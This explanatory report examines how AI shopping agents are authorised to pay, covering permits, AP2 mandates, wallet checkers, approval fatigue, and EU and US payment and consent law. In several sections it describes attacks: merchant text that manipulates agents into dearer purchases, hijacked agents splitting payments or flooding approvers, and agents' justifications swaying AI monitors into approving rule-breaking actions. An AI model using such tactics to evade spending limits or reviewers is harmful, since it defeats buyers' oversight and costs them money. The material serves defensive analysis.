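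An ordinary token transfer, such as the 68-byte instruction that a wallet would decode as "Send 25 USDC to Bean & Byte", fixes the recipient and the amount but has no expiry. This causes little trouble if the wallet sends the transfer to the network at once and the network processes it promptly. But if the wallet gives the signed transaction to the agent, the agent can hold it and send it after the buyer's Friday deadline. You et al. therefore recommend that wallets refuse ordinary transfers when the buyer has set a deadline, and instead use a format whose contract enforces the date.

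Money can go to the wrong address even when the signed payee is correct. Some x402 payments go through Permit2 and carry the shop's address in an extra signed field. The official x402 contract pays that address, but a look-alike contract could accept the same message format, ignore the field and send the money elsewhere. The wallet therefore has to recognise the contract that will use the signature, because that contract's code determines whether the signed address is paid.

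Changes to the tokens could limit how long allowances last. Under the Ethereum draft on expiring approvals, most allowances would expire after a maximum period that the token sets, one day in the draft's example. The period starts when somebody submits the permit, so if the shop submitted it a minute before the Friday deadline, it could spend until almost the end of Saturday, and still send the money anywhere. *ERC-7674* (Shape, Melnik and Croubois, 2024) proposes approvals that last for a single transaction, because people often need an approval only once and often leave part of it unused. Neither proposal helps with a token whose contract doesn't adopt it.

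### How wallet checks performed

You et al. built a checker called Closure, which takes the data a wallet is about to sign and calculates the limits of what it could allow. The coffee permit could allow up to 25 USDC on Base to go to any recipient at any time from now on. Closure compares this with the buyer's limits and blocks the wallet from signing, listing the recipient and the time as the reasons. If it doesn't recognise a contract, it assumes the worst case.

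To test it, they generated 2,130 objects of the 13 kinds. Some were correct payments, and others had a fault, such as a look-alike payee, the wrong number of decimals or a date that was too late. They then ran 62,979 short programs against the contracts' code on a local test network to try to misuse each object, for example by submitting it early and spending late, or by using it again. For 1,680 objects, at least one program made a transfer outside the buyer's limits, and for the other 450, none did.

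| Check | Violating objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Simulating the intended payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation, plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
| List of approved addresses, with amount, token and network | 646 of 1,680 |
| Matching fields | 570 of 1,680 |
| Matching fields and expiry date | 295 of 1,680 |
| Matching fields and expiry date, plus the address list | 265 of 1,680 |
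| x402 check, with requirements based on the buyer's limits | 120 of 780 |
| x402 check, with requirements written by the merchant | 690 of 780 |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

Closure also accepted all 450 of the other objects, while the address list wrongly refused 108 of them. The x402 checks apply only to some kinds of payment, so their total is 780.

The 265 objects that passed the field, expiry and address checks were not equally dangerous. Ninety were like the coffee permit: every displayed value was correct, but the money could still go elsewhere, move late, or both. Another 30 were retries that authorised the same payment twice. The rest were less serious. Another 90 merely became usable before the buyer's period began, and 55 exceeded the cap by a tiny fraction of a cent, which few buyers would care much about.

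One of the 90 was a permit for 285.09 USDC that named the correct payee. It passed the field, expiry and address checks and the simulation. A program submitted the permit immediately, then moved the full amount to an attacker's address 30 days after the buyer's limits had expired.

The amount on the screen can also differ from what the buyer could lose. If a program uses 18 decimals for USDC instead of six, 25 dollars becomes 25 trillion. A transfer of that amount fails because nobody has the money, but an allowance of that amount lets the spender take the buyer's whole balance.

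The same researchers wrote the checker and most of the programs that attacked it, so they could have overlooked the same problem in both. If a program moves money outside the limits after a check has accepted the object, that check has failed, no matter who wrote the program. But Closure's perfect score depends on the programs having tried everything that could go wrong.

The early test programs had gaps. For instance, they never collected a repeating allowance in every period. You et al. found such gaps when Closure and the programs disagreed, and report that they always corrected the test software and never changed Closure. As a further check, they used a general testing tool that composes its own sequences of actions. It found violations in 49 of the 56 faulty objects it tried and in none that Closure had accepted. It missed the other seven mostly because the misuse needed exact timing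 or a precise amount, so finding no violations doesn't prove that an object is safe.

The mathematical proof gives better support for Closure, but it assumes that the checker describes each contract correctly and that the buyer has granted no other risky permissions. The percentages don't estimate what happens in practice, because the researchers chose the faults and how many objects to make with each. They didn't measure how often real agents ask for permits like the one for the coffee.

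### A signed purchase and an unsigned choice

A payment can respect every limit and still buy the wrong thing. For example, if an 18-dollar bag of coffee would have met the buyer's request, the agent could still send Bean & Byte 24 dollars for a different bag through an ERC-3009 transfer. That transfer is within the buyer's limits because it goes to the right payee, totals less than 25 dollars and happens before Friday.

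*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that AP2's signatures cover the order and the payment but not the agent's reasons for choosing the product. Merchants write their own product descriptions, and a false statement in one can lead an agent to choose a more expensive item. The order then contains a real product at its listed price, so every signature and hash is correct even though the agent was misled when choosing it. In the paper's tests, the success rate of this manipulation ranged from about 1% for one Anthropic model to 73% for one Google model, so a payment protocol can't rely on the agent to resist it.

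Part of their remedy checks the order against what the shop displayed. Each item and price has to match the listing, the total has to equal the sum of the lines, and the payee has to be the merchant that showed the product. This catches an added item or a changed price. It correctly accepted all 68 orders in which a merchant had influenced only the agent's choice, since nothing in those orders was inconsistent.

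They therefore require the buyer to confirm the extra spending if the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request and the buyer has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 orders. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product: all those made without a budget and none of the eight made with one.

Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid the unnecessary questions. But the coffee buyer's 25 dollars is a budget, so under the rule a merchant could presumably move the agent from the 18-dollar bag to the 24-dollar one without prompting a question. The rule also doesn't catch a poor product that is the cheapest, and it helps only buyers who read the question before answering.

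Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider study of AP2 version 0.2 in August. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one system setup. They found that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the buyer's intent if somebody had already manipulated the information the agent used. They had no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built one and attacked it. Their results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a finished product or whether a bank's checks would stop the payment.

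They also recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum instead of a general price range, and that it state when there is no limit on who can be paid. A missing limit is easy to leave off the screen because the software has no field to decode.

### How to describe lasting powers

The coffee permit has the same problem. Its data contain no recipient and no end date for the spending, so a wallet that only translates each field won't show either. The screen has to show what the approval lets other people do, including where there is no limit.

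You and colleagues suggest this wording: "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". It is much better than the list of fields, though slightly too broad. Anyone holding the permit can submit it, but only someone with control of Bean & Byte's address can spend the allowance. A more exact version would be:

> Bean & Byte, or anyone who gets control of its account, can take up to 25 USDC from you and send it to any address. This permission has no end date. Friday is only the last day to activate it.

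Other requests need different additions:

| Request | What the fields suggest | What the person also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | "Amount: unlimited" | The spender can take all your USDC, including any you receive later, until you cancel. |
| 25 USDC a day for a week | "25 USDC per day" | The total can reach 175 USDC. |
| Signed transfer that the agent keeps | "Send 25 USDC to Bean & Byte" | The agent can send this at any time, even after Friday. |
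| ERC-3009 transfer | "Send 22 USDC to Bean & Byte" | This can happen only once, and only until the end of Friday. |

Wallets could get this information from the descriptor files that already help them decode transactions. In the Ethereum format, a developer could label the permit's date "Activate by" instead of "Deadline". The permit has no field showing that the recipient is unrestricted, so the developer would have to say so in the general description of the request, for example "Allow spending, to any address".

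For a single purchase, the wallet shouldn't need any of these warnings. Someone buying one bag of coffee has no reason to give the shop lasting power over their account, so the wallet can refuse the permit and tell the agent to request an ERC-3009 transfer. The warnings are more useful when a person wants a lasting permission, such as for a subscription. The screen should then also explain how to cancel the permission, because an allowance with no end date otherwise lasts until somebody spends it.

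## Can a person approve limits in advance instead of each purchase?

A person who drinks coffee every day may prefer to set the terms once and let the agent make each purchase. They might tell it, "Buy me good coffee every week until the end of January, from Bean & Byte or Kettle Lane, for at most 25 dollars a time and 80 dollars in all." Nobody has chosen a bag or a price yet, so no screen can show the final purchase. The buyer can confirm only the limits, which software has to apply later, when the buyer isn't there.

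### How an open mandate works

In AP2's autonomous mode, the buyer signs open mandates and the agent signs the closed ones. AP2's documentation gives the order of events, which for the coffee would be:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain limits and the agent's public key. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the other one, which ties them together.
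2. The trusted surface shows the limits. If the buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both mandates, and the buyer can leave.
3. On Friday, the agent finds a bag at Bean & Byte for 22 dollars and gets the shop's signed order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this bag and signs them with its own key. Each one contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
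5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and tests the payment against the buyer's limits, then issues a payment token.
6. Bean & Byte receives the open and closed checkout mandates and tests the order in the same way. The payment processor checks that the hashes match.

The agent's key is an opaque value that the buyer has no reason to read. Someone who copies the open mandate can't spend with it without this key, which is needed to sign the closed mandate. A hijacked agent can still request a signature, so AP2 suggests that deterministic code check each closed mandate before it is signed.

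The agent shows each company only the limits that company needs, so Bean & Byte doesn't have to learn that Kettle Lane was also on the list. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes to keep the shop from counting the hidden entries.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in its worked example last one hour, and the agent uses them within 20 seconds. The coffee order needs a permission that lasts almost two months, which gives an attacker much longer to take over the agent before the permission expires.

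### Which limits software can test

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines most of the limits this buyer needs, and the Checkout Mandate adds limits on shops and products.

| The buyer's words | Limit in the mandates | What a program needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| from Bean & Byte or Kettle Lane | a list of two merchants | the payee |
| at most 25 dollars a time | a maximum amount | the price |
| until the end of January | a latest payment date | the date of this payment |
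| every week | a weekly recurrence | the date of the last payment |
| 80 dollars in all | a budget | the sum of all earlier payments |
| good coffee | none | |

AP2 can limit products only through a list of acceptable item identifiers with a quantity. The agent could list four coffees it considers good, and the buyer could read the names and remove one, which is much better than approving the word "good". But the agent can then buy only the listed coffees, so an order fails if it is for a better coffee that Kettle Lane starts selling in January, or for an old one that has been given a new product number.

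One of AP2's examples has the same difficulty. A user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, "close to the main stage", for no more than 1,000 dollars. A program can check the number of tickets and the price, but not whether the seats are close enough, and there may be no ticket identifiers to list before the sale begins. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit if they also define exactly how to evaluate them, so a ticket seller could add one for rows A to F. Nobody can write such a rule for good coffee without first deciding what the buyer likes. For a condition like that, the merchant can bring the buyer back to approve the final order.

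AP2 accepts that a prompt injection may lead the agent to choose a poor product, and relies on the limits to cap the loss. Here, the buyer could get $80 worth of bad coffee from two shops they chose. Most people could accept that, provided everyone enforces the limits the buyer read.

That isn't certain even for the amounts. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment in whole cents, but its example, 100.50, is presumably in dollars. AP2 states no unit for the budget and gives 1000.00 as an example. If an agent wrote the coffee budget as 8000, a trusted surface that treated it as cents would show $80, while a credential provider that treated it as dollars would allow $8,000.

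### Adding up the purchases

A program can test most of these limits from the order in front of it, but a budget depends on what the agent has already spent. Suppose the agent shops on these Fridays:

| Date | Price | Total with this bag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | $22.00 | $22.00 | paid |
| 18 December | $24.50 | $46.50 | paid |
| 1 January | $21.00 | $67.50 | paid |
| 8 January | $24.00 | $91.50 | refused |

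The last bag is under 25 dollars, comes from an approved shop and arrives in time. Only the running total stops it.

Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference code does not keep this total. The company that builds on the code has to store the payments and add them up. If it doesn't, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even when together they exceed it. The weekly limit also depends on a record of earlier payments. Without any record, the agent could presumably buy any number of 25-dollar bags until the end of January, even though the buyer had signed a budget of 80 dollars.

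The credential provider sees each payment it approves, so it is the natural choice to keep the total. But an open mandate can list cards held by different companies, and each company then sees only part of the spending.

A budget can also fail to cap total spending. Dakota, whose payment product lets users set spending rules for agents, warns that each payee may have its own budget. With a limit of 80 dollars per shop, an agent can spend 160 dollars at two shops, and adding a third raises the total to 240 without changing any amount the user approved. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule has an overall ceiling. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, since the new one starts with an unused budget. Dakota always allows a payee to be removed.

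Without a limit on the total, an attacker can avoid a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into small ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, this always worked against an approval rule that checked only single payments, and never against one that also limited the total. By default, their gateway requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data.

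Two purchases at the same moment are another risk, because neither shop knows about the other purchase. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Taken literally, this rule would also forbid the second week's coffee order, because the shop accepted the first one. The weekly limit must therefore be meant as an exception. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

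### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google have introduced a related framework called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a single tamper-resistant record of the consumer's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent, and the resulting transaction. The consumer has to complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything. Shops, card issuers and whoever settles a dispute each see only the parts they need, and no participant sees the whole record.

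In the coffee example, keeping the instructions with the transaction would let an investigator see that the buyer allowed 80 dollars and the agent spent 91.50. But the biometric step, like any fingerprint check, doesn't show that the buyer noticed the budget.

Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2, and both build on work by EMVCo, the card networks' standards body. For example, AP2's documentation includes a sample request to the buyer's wallet for a card credential in an EMVCo format. Two FIDO Alliance working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are now continuing the work of standardising AP2.

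A screen for the coffee limits could read:

> Until 31 January, your agent can buy coffee from Bean & Byte and Kettle Lane without asking you again. It can spend up to $25 a week and $80 in all. It will choose from the four coffees below.

The buyer also needs to know how to cancel. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates and notify them even when it acts alone. The specification doesn't cover managing mandates through a separate trusted surface, such as a bank's app. A buyer who suspects the agent may therefore have to cancel through an app from the company that provides it, so a short expiry is worth the trouble of renewing the mandate.

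### Every purchase, the limits, or neither

Designers disagree about how much a person should still confirm. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before completing each purchase, and AP2 offers the same option when the buyer is present. Approval during a task is common for other actions too. A survey by Wang, Li and Tian, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, found some form of it in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

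If the agent asks every time, the buyer can see details of the final order that no limit could have included, such as when the coffee will arrive or whether the shop has replaced their usual roast with a cheaper one. Nobody has to keep a running total, and a mistaken approval affects only one purchase. But the buyer has to be available and attentive each time. Concert tickets may sell out while the agent waits for an answer, and a person who has approved forty sensible orders may not read the next one.

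With AP2's autonomous mode and Dakota's spending rules, the buyer approves limits instead of each purchase. The buyer can read one screen carefully, at a time that suits them, and software then applies the same limits consistently to every purchase. But one careless approval covers every purchase that follows.

Kodathala and colleagues' simulations show both effects. Their gateway lets a user tick "allow similar" on an approval card. The gateway, not the agent, then writes a lasting permission that always restricts the recipient, account, file path or web address, and sets a maximum number of uses, a total and an expiry. In one test, the agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient. A simulated approver who reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change approved this 20% of the time without the option and never with it. A careless approver, who approves 30% of cards unread,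 approved it 30% of the time without the option and 70% with it. The test had only 20 trials per case and no human participants, but the mechanism is plausible.

Other products let a second AI model decide routine cases. Kodathala and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose "auto mode" became the default in 2026. A model doesn't lose patience, and it costs very little to run. The more than 6,000 decisions in their experiment with 15 models cost $8.48 in total. When shown the trusted card, those models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and their answers changed little between runs.

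The reviewing models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible one, refusing 88% of those cases. A payment thief would use this kind of substitution, such as a wrong account number that looks ordinary. Kodathala and colleagues also cite a study in which an agent's justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve actions that broke the rules, though the models they tested themselves mostly ignored the explanation when given the card. Reviewers can also fail to answer. A content filter blocked 19 of one model's replies, and another model sometimes reached its text limit before deciding.

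Protocol designers are more sceptical of AI approval than the makers of coding agents are. Microsoft's approval design doesn't accept a language model's output in place of a required human decision, and AP2 doesn't let a language model act as the trusted surface. An attacker who can plant text that fools the shopping agent may also be able to fool an AI reviewer that reads the same text.

Payments are probably safest when deterministic code enforces the limits and a reviewing model can stop a purchase within them but never approve one outside them. If the model wrongly stops the 22-dollar coffee purchase, the buyer only has to answer one more question. The signed limit would offer little protection if the model could wrongly raise the budget.

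### How much approval fatigue matters

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve more readily after many requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. They compared rules about when to ask, over 21,840 trials:

| The agent asks about | Sessions in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| everything | 0.35 |
| nothing | 0.62 |
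| only amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

Asking selectively looks slightly better than asking about everything, but it failed for a different reason. Fewer questions made the simulated approver more reliable, but most of the successful attacks never reached it. Harmful actions that the rule allowed without a question account for 0.25 of the 0.31, and requests the approver saw account for the other 0.06.

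Kodathala and colleagues assumed how quickly the simulated approver tires rather than measuring it in people. When they changed that speed, the order of the rules changed too, and they treat the result only as a test of how much the assumption matters. The gap between 0.35 and 0.31 is therefore no reason to prefer one rule. The simulation also can't show whether approving limits in advance helps, because none of its tasks repeated a similar action, and lasting permissions had no effect.

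The number of approval questions in ordinary use may be modest. On 97 harmless test tasks, designs that tied approval to the exact action produced an average of 0.75 questions per task, or seven or eight in a ten-task session. But a hijacked agent can deliberately tire the user with repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure limits on requests in seven agent frameworks and found none. In five of them, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals.

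Their own gateway normally shows one card at a time in a session and locks the requester out after three refusals. Flooding their simulated approver with requests always succeeded without these limits, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. Rate limits give the attacker fewer attempts, but the person can still make a mistake on each one. A maximum that software enforces holds no matter how many requests arrive.

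### Agent purchases under the draft EU regulation

European payment law was written for a person who approves each payment. Its dynamic linking rule ties the buyer's authentication to a specific amount and payee, but the coffee mandate contains only a maximum amount and a list of two shops. Signing the mandate therefore does not appear to authenticate a 22-dollar payment to Bean & Byte three weeks later.

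An agent company might hope to avoid the problem by treating the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction. This is a charge that the merchant makes without the customer taking part, such as a monthly subscription fee, and it can go through without strong customer authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this won't work under the EU's draft Payment Services Regulation. Berryman, who works in payment authentication, gives these reasons:

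- When a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer has triggered the payment, not the merchant.
- Article 3(67) requires the customer to give the mandate to the payee, under an agreement between the two. A shopping mandate normally goes to the agent.
- Article 91(2) removes the authentication requirement only for payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

The agent company could reply that the buyer took no part in the coffee order, being asleep when the agent placed it. That may be a fair answer to the last point, but it doesn't change who received the mandate. Labelling the payment differently in 3-D Secure, the system that online shops use to authenticate card payments, doesn't help either. The system has a code for "other payment", but Berryman points out that the code records only what the requester claims.

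This is one practitioner's reading, and the regulation was not yet law when Berryman published it on 3 November 2026. Parliament's economic committee approved the deal in May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) refers to an "early second reading agreement", so Parliament should approve the Council's text without reopening it. The rules will start to apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. If the EU publishes them in January 2027, they would start to apply between July and October 2028.

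A small coffee order might avoid authentication anyway under the present exemptions for small payments and trusted payees. For larger purchases, Berryman sees one remaining option, which is for the customer to give a standing mandate to the merchant itself. The customer must authenticate when setting it up remotely if the payment provider is involved. The mandate could let Bean & Byte charge for coffee every week, but that is an ordinary subscription, and the agent couldn't use it to switch to Kettle Lane when the coffee there was cheaper.

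## Is a person bound by an approval they could not read?

Suppose a buyer expects to pay Bean & Byte 22 dollars for coffee. Their phone asks them to approve transaction 9f3c61d0…, they press the button, and the money goes to a stranger. The wallet company can produce a valid signature from the buyer's key, but the buyer can truthfully say they never agreed to pay a stranger. A well-known philosophical account of consent supports the buyer. Contract law is much less favourable to people who sign without reading, and payment law puts most of the burden of proof on the bank.

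### Consent to a description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines consent as agreement to somebody's action "under a certain description". In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2003) groups consent with believing and hoping, as an attitude to a statement about an action rather than to the action itself. Such attitudes don't pass automatically from one statement to another. For example, a person can believe that Bean & Byte sells good coffee without believing it of the shop at 14 Mill Street, if they don't know the two are the same shop.

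O'Neill's real example is Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, where some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, because a person who agrees to one description need not have agreed to what it implies. Nor need they have agreed to consequences they don't know about. In an earlier article, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill adds that when a description is false or "economical with the truth", the consent may not justify the action at all.

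The buyer's payment has at least two true descriptions. It is the transaction with the digest 9f3c61d0…, and it is a payment of 22 dollars to a stranger. On O'Neill's account, approving it under the first description doesn't count as approving it under the second. The digest identifies the transaction more exactly than any sentence on a card could, but the buyer can't compare the digest with what they want.

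This argument could also mean that approving a readable card isn't binding, because the card leaves things out too. By the same logic, somebody who approves "22 dollars to Bean & Byte" hasn't agreed to coffee that arrives on Monday. O'Neill accepts that completely specific consent is an illusion and proposes instead that people get a limited amount of accurate, relevant information, with easy ways to ask for more and to withdraw. A card with the payee and amount at the top and the full order one tap away meets the information requirements, but a bare digest doesn't. Withdrawal is harder with either, because a completed blockchain transfer, like the removal of an appendix in O'Neill's example, can't be reversed.

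### Choosing not to read

People tick boxes to accept terms they have never opened, and few would say this alone makes their agreement worthless. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defends this view with a *Voluntary Ignorance Principle*. If the other party has properly disclosed certain facts and the person chooses not to learn them, their ignorance of those facts doesn't invalidate their consent. In Dougherty's example, a pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign about hazardous waste and then takes a shortcut through the site can't blame the officials who put up the sign.

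The principle applies to an approver who could have opened the payment details and didn't, but not to one who saw only a digest, because no amount of effort would have revealed the payee. A message with dozens of readable fields is a borderline case. Dougherty says people take responsibility for not reading terms "of reasonable length", and a message that puts the payee's name in the 54th field is probably too long to qualify.

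People who knowingly sign blind might be said to accept the risk. Dougherty allows something similar for a person who has tried and failed to understand a disclosure. They can still take responsibility if they know roughly how likely and how serious the bad outcomes are. Someone whose wallet holds 30 dollars may know enough, since they can't lose more than that. Bybit's signers didn't know enough, because they thought they were moving about 13,000 ether and their signatures cost the company more than 400,000. Dougherty's principle also requires the other party to have made a reasonable effort to explain, which a company hasn't done if it could have displayed the payee but showed a digest instead.

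Dougherty raises a more difficult case, in which Taylor asks to do something as a surprise and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to consent while knowing almost nothing about the action. One reply is that Cameron has a rough idea of what counts as a surprise, and could fairly complain if it turned out to be a punch. A buyer who asks for coffee and then approves a digest is in much the same position, and could fairly complain if the payment went to a thief. If the buyer has consented to anything, it is to what the agent told them, and the digest adds nothing to that.

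*Contentment is not consent*, an article about the liberty of disabled people, discusses another of Dougherty's cases, in which a patient and a medic share no language. Valid consent is then "impossible", and the medic must openly justify the treatment by the patient's interests. A payment company could likewise justify an unreadable payment by a readable spending limit that the buyer had approved earlier, but not by the buyer's click to approve the payment itself. The article adds that refusal doesn't require the understanding that consent does. A person who can't read a digest can still say no, and the system should respect that.

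### The signature rule

In 1934 an English court held a buyer to terms she hadn't read. Mrs L'Estrange had bought an automatic slot machine that didn't work properly, on a form whose small print excluded every implied warranty. The seller had not misrepresented the terms, according to the headnote of ICLR's *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934). Lord Justice Scrutton held that without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer, and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual?*, trace this rule partly to the objective view of contract, under which other people may rely on what a signature appears to mean, whatever the signer privately thought.

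Four years later, in *Cashin v Cashin*, the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, stated the rule and its conditions. *Whether a person can be held bound by recitals of deed* (lawweb.in, 2018) reproduces the passage. The signer was neither blind nor illiterate, nobody had deceived him, and he had "ample opportunity of reading the deed". He was bound because he had chosen to sign the deed, even if he had never read or understood it.

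English law also has a narrow defence called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"). The leading case is *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. Mrs Gallie had agreed to give her house to her nephew if she could live there rent-free for life. She couldn't find her glasses, so she relied on what her nephew and his friend Lee told her about the document. It transferred the house to Lee, not her nephew, and Lee mortgaged it and stopped paying. According to *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)*, a summary for law students, the misrepresentation made her agreement with Lee voidable, but she lost against the building society that had lent him the money.

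The defence requires a document that differs essentially, in substance or in kind, from the one the signer intended to sign. It is also open to few people. *The Narrow Doctrine of Non Est Factum Under English Common Law* quotes Lord Reid's description of them as people who, "through no fault of their own", are unable to understand a document without an explanation because of poor education, illness or innate incapacity.

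### What carries over to unreadable data

The signature rule fits an approver who ignores a readable card. If the wallet showed "25 USDC to Bean & Byte" and its owner didn't look, the owner is in Mrs L'Estrange's position, and a shop that relied on the approval has a fair claim to the money.

The rule fits a digest badly. The small print in the slot machine contract was hard to read, but a determined buyer could have read it. Nobody can read the payee in a digest, so the Privy Council's condition, an opportunity to read, is not met. Lord Reid was describing a few unfortunate people, but his central phrase comes close to describing everyone who signs a digest, since none of them can understand it without an explanation. A court might still find them at fault for signing something they knew they couldn't read.

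Even a blameless signer would have to show that the result was different enough from what they intended. Mrs Gallie expected her nephew to get the house and Lee got it instead, but the House of Lords held that this difference was not enough. A signer who approved the right amount to the wrong payee might lose for the same reason. Bybit's signers would have a better argument, because they meant to make a transfer and instead gave away control of the whole wallet. But a court can't make a blockchain reverse a transfer, so winning would help only against somebody the court can order to pay.

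Misrepresentation may be a more promising defence. In a case that Trans-Lex reproduces, a dry cleaner's assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it actually excluded liability for any damage. The cleaner couldn't rely on the clause, though the assistant's mistake was innocent. An AI agent that wrongly describes a payment makes the same kind of mistake, but it normally works for the buyer, whereas the assistant worked for the cleaner. An honest shop could therefore reply that it misrepresented nothing. That reply wouldn't help a shop that had planted the false description on its own page.

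Canadian courts have added an exception that may fit better. A party can't enforce terms if it knew, or had reason to know, that the signer was mistaken about them, according to a judgment quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for a party to be liable*. Whoever asks for approval of a digest knows that the signer can't read it. This makes it hard to argue that the signature looked like agreement to unusual terms, though it doesn't by itself prove that the signer was mistaken.

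### When a payment counts as authorised

Contract law determines which terms bind the buyer. Whether a bank may keep the buyer's money after a disputed payment depends mostly on payment law, which starts from a different position.

The main EU law is still the second Payment Services Directive, Directive (EU) 2015/2366, until the new regulation replaces it. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer denies having authorised it, Article 72 requires the provider to prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment, and that no technical fault affected it. But the recorded use of a card or app "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or that they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

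A recorded authentication is weak evidence in the coffee dispute because the log would contain a valid approval whether the screen showed the stranger's name or Bean & Byte's. To win, the bank would need more evidence, such as proof of what its app displayed. The words "not necessarily" still allow a court to find the log convincing when the other facts support it.

Article 64 lets the payer and bank agree on the form of consent, so a bank might write into its terms that approving a digest counts as consent, but this would be risky. Dynamic linking requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and payee, so unless the payment were exempt, the bank would be relying on a screen that broke the rules. The Directive also generally forbids providers from using contract terms to weaken its protections for consumers, although businesses can agree to give up some of them, including Article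 72.

The consent requirement in Article 64 doesn't protect every buyer who has been deceived. If the app correctly showed "22 dollars to Bean & Byte", the buyer approved, and Bean & Byte turned out to be a fraud, the payment would normally count as authorised. If the app showed a false payee, the buyer would have a much better case that the payment was unauthorised, because they consented to a different one.

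US law depends on the type of payment:

| Payment | When the customer is responsible | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card or electronic transfer (Electronic Fund Transfer Act, 15 U.S.C. 1693a and 1693g) | the consumer made it, or somebody with actual authority did | the bank |
| Consumer credit card (Truth in Lending Act, 15 U.S.C. 1602 and 1643) | the cardholder made it, or somebody with actual, implied or apparent authority did | the card issuer |
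| Business wire transfer (Uniform Commercial Code, sections 4A-202 and 4A-203) | the business authorised it, or the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | the bank must prove that it followed the procedure |

Like the European rule, the two consumer laws place the burden of proof on the bank, but both have gaps that affect agents. A payment isn't unauthorised if the customer benefited from it, so someone who keeps the wrong coffee probably can't call the charge unauthorised. The debit rules also exclude transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access. If a family member or co-worker with such access exceeds their instructions, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission, according to the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the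 Act.

It is uncertain how this applies to software. An agentic wallet can't be legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A bank could argue that the consumer used the agent as a tool to make the payment, or gave the agent's operator access, and the consumer loses either way. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the consumer has a better case, because the same commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when somebody obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery.

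A business is even worse off. If its bank followed the agreed procedure, a payment order can bind the business even though nobody there authorised it, with an exception for some intrusions that didn't come through the business. If the agreed procedure is a signature over a digest, the signature could bind the company regardless of what the employee saw.

### What the record can prove

A dispute over an agent's payment involves several claims that people tend to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

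| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The buyer's key signed these data | the signature and the public key |
| The buyer was the one using the device | the device's report of a fingerprint or PIN check |
| The screen showed these values | a reason to trust the program that drew the screen |
| The buyer read and understood them | the buyer's own account and what they did before and afterwards |

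Cryptography can prove that an approval was signed, but no signature can prove that the buyer understood it. Kodathala and colleagues claim that their own receipts prove only the signing, unless the page displayed the confirmation card accurately. Android Protected Confirmation also signed the displayed text, which is evidence of what the screen showed if the phone's hardware is sound.

AP2 is bolder. It lists checks to make on a disputed purchase, which for the coffee would run as follows:

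1. Verify the Checkout Mandate and compute the hash of the shop's signed order again.
2. Check that the shop's receipt refers to this mandate.
3. Verify the Payment Mandate against the same order hash.
4. Check that the payment receipt refers to this Payment Mandate.

If everything matches, AP2 treats the mandates as usable "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". The checks prevent the shop from substituting another order afterwards and the buyer from pretending that the signed order was for something else. But all four steps only compare documents with one another, so they don't verify what the screen showed.

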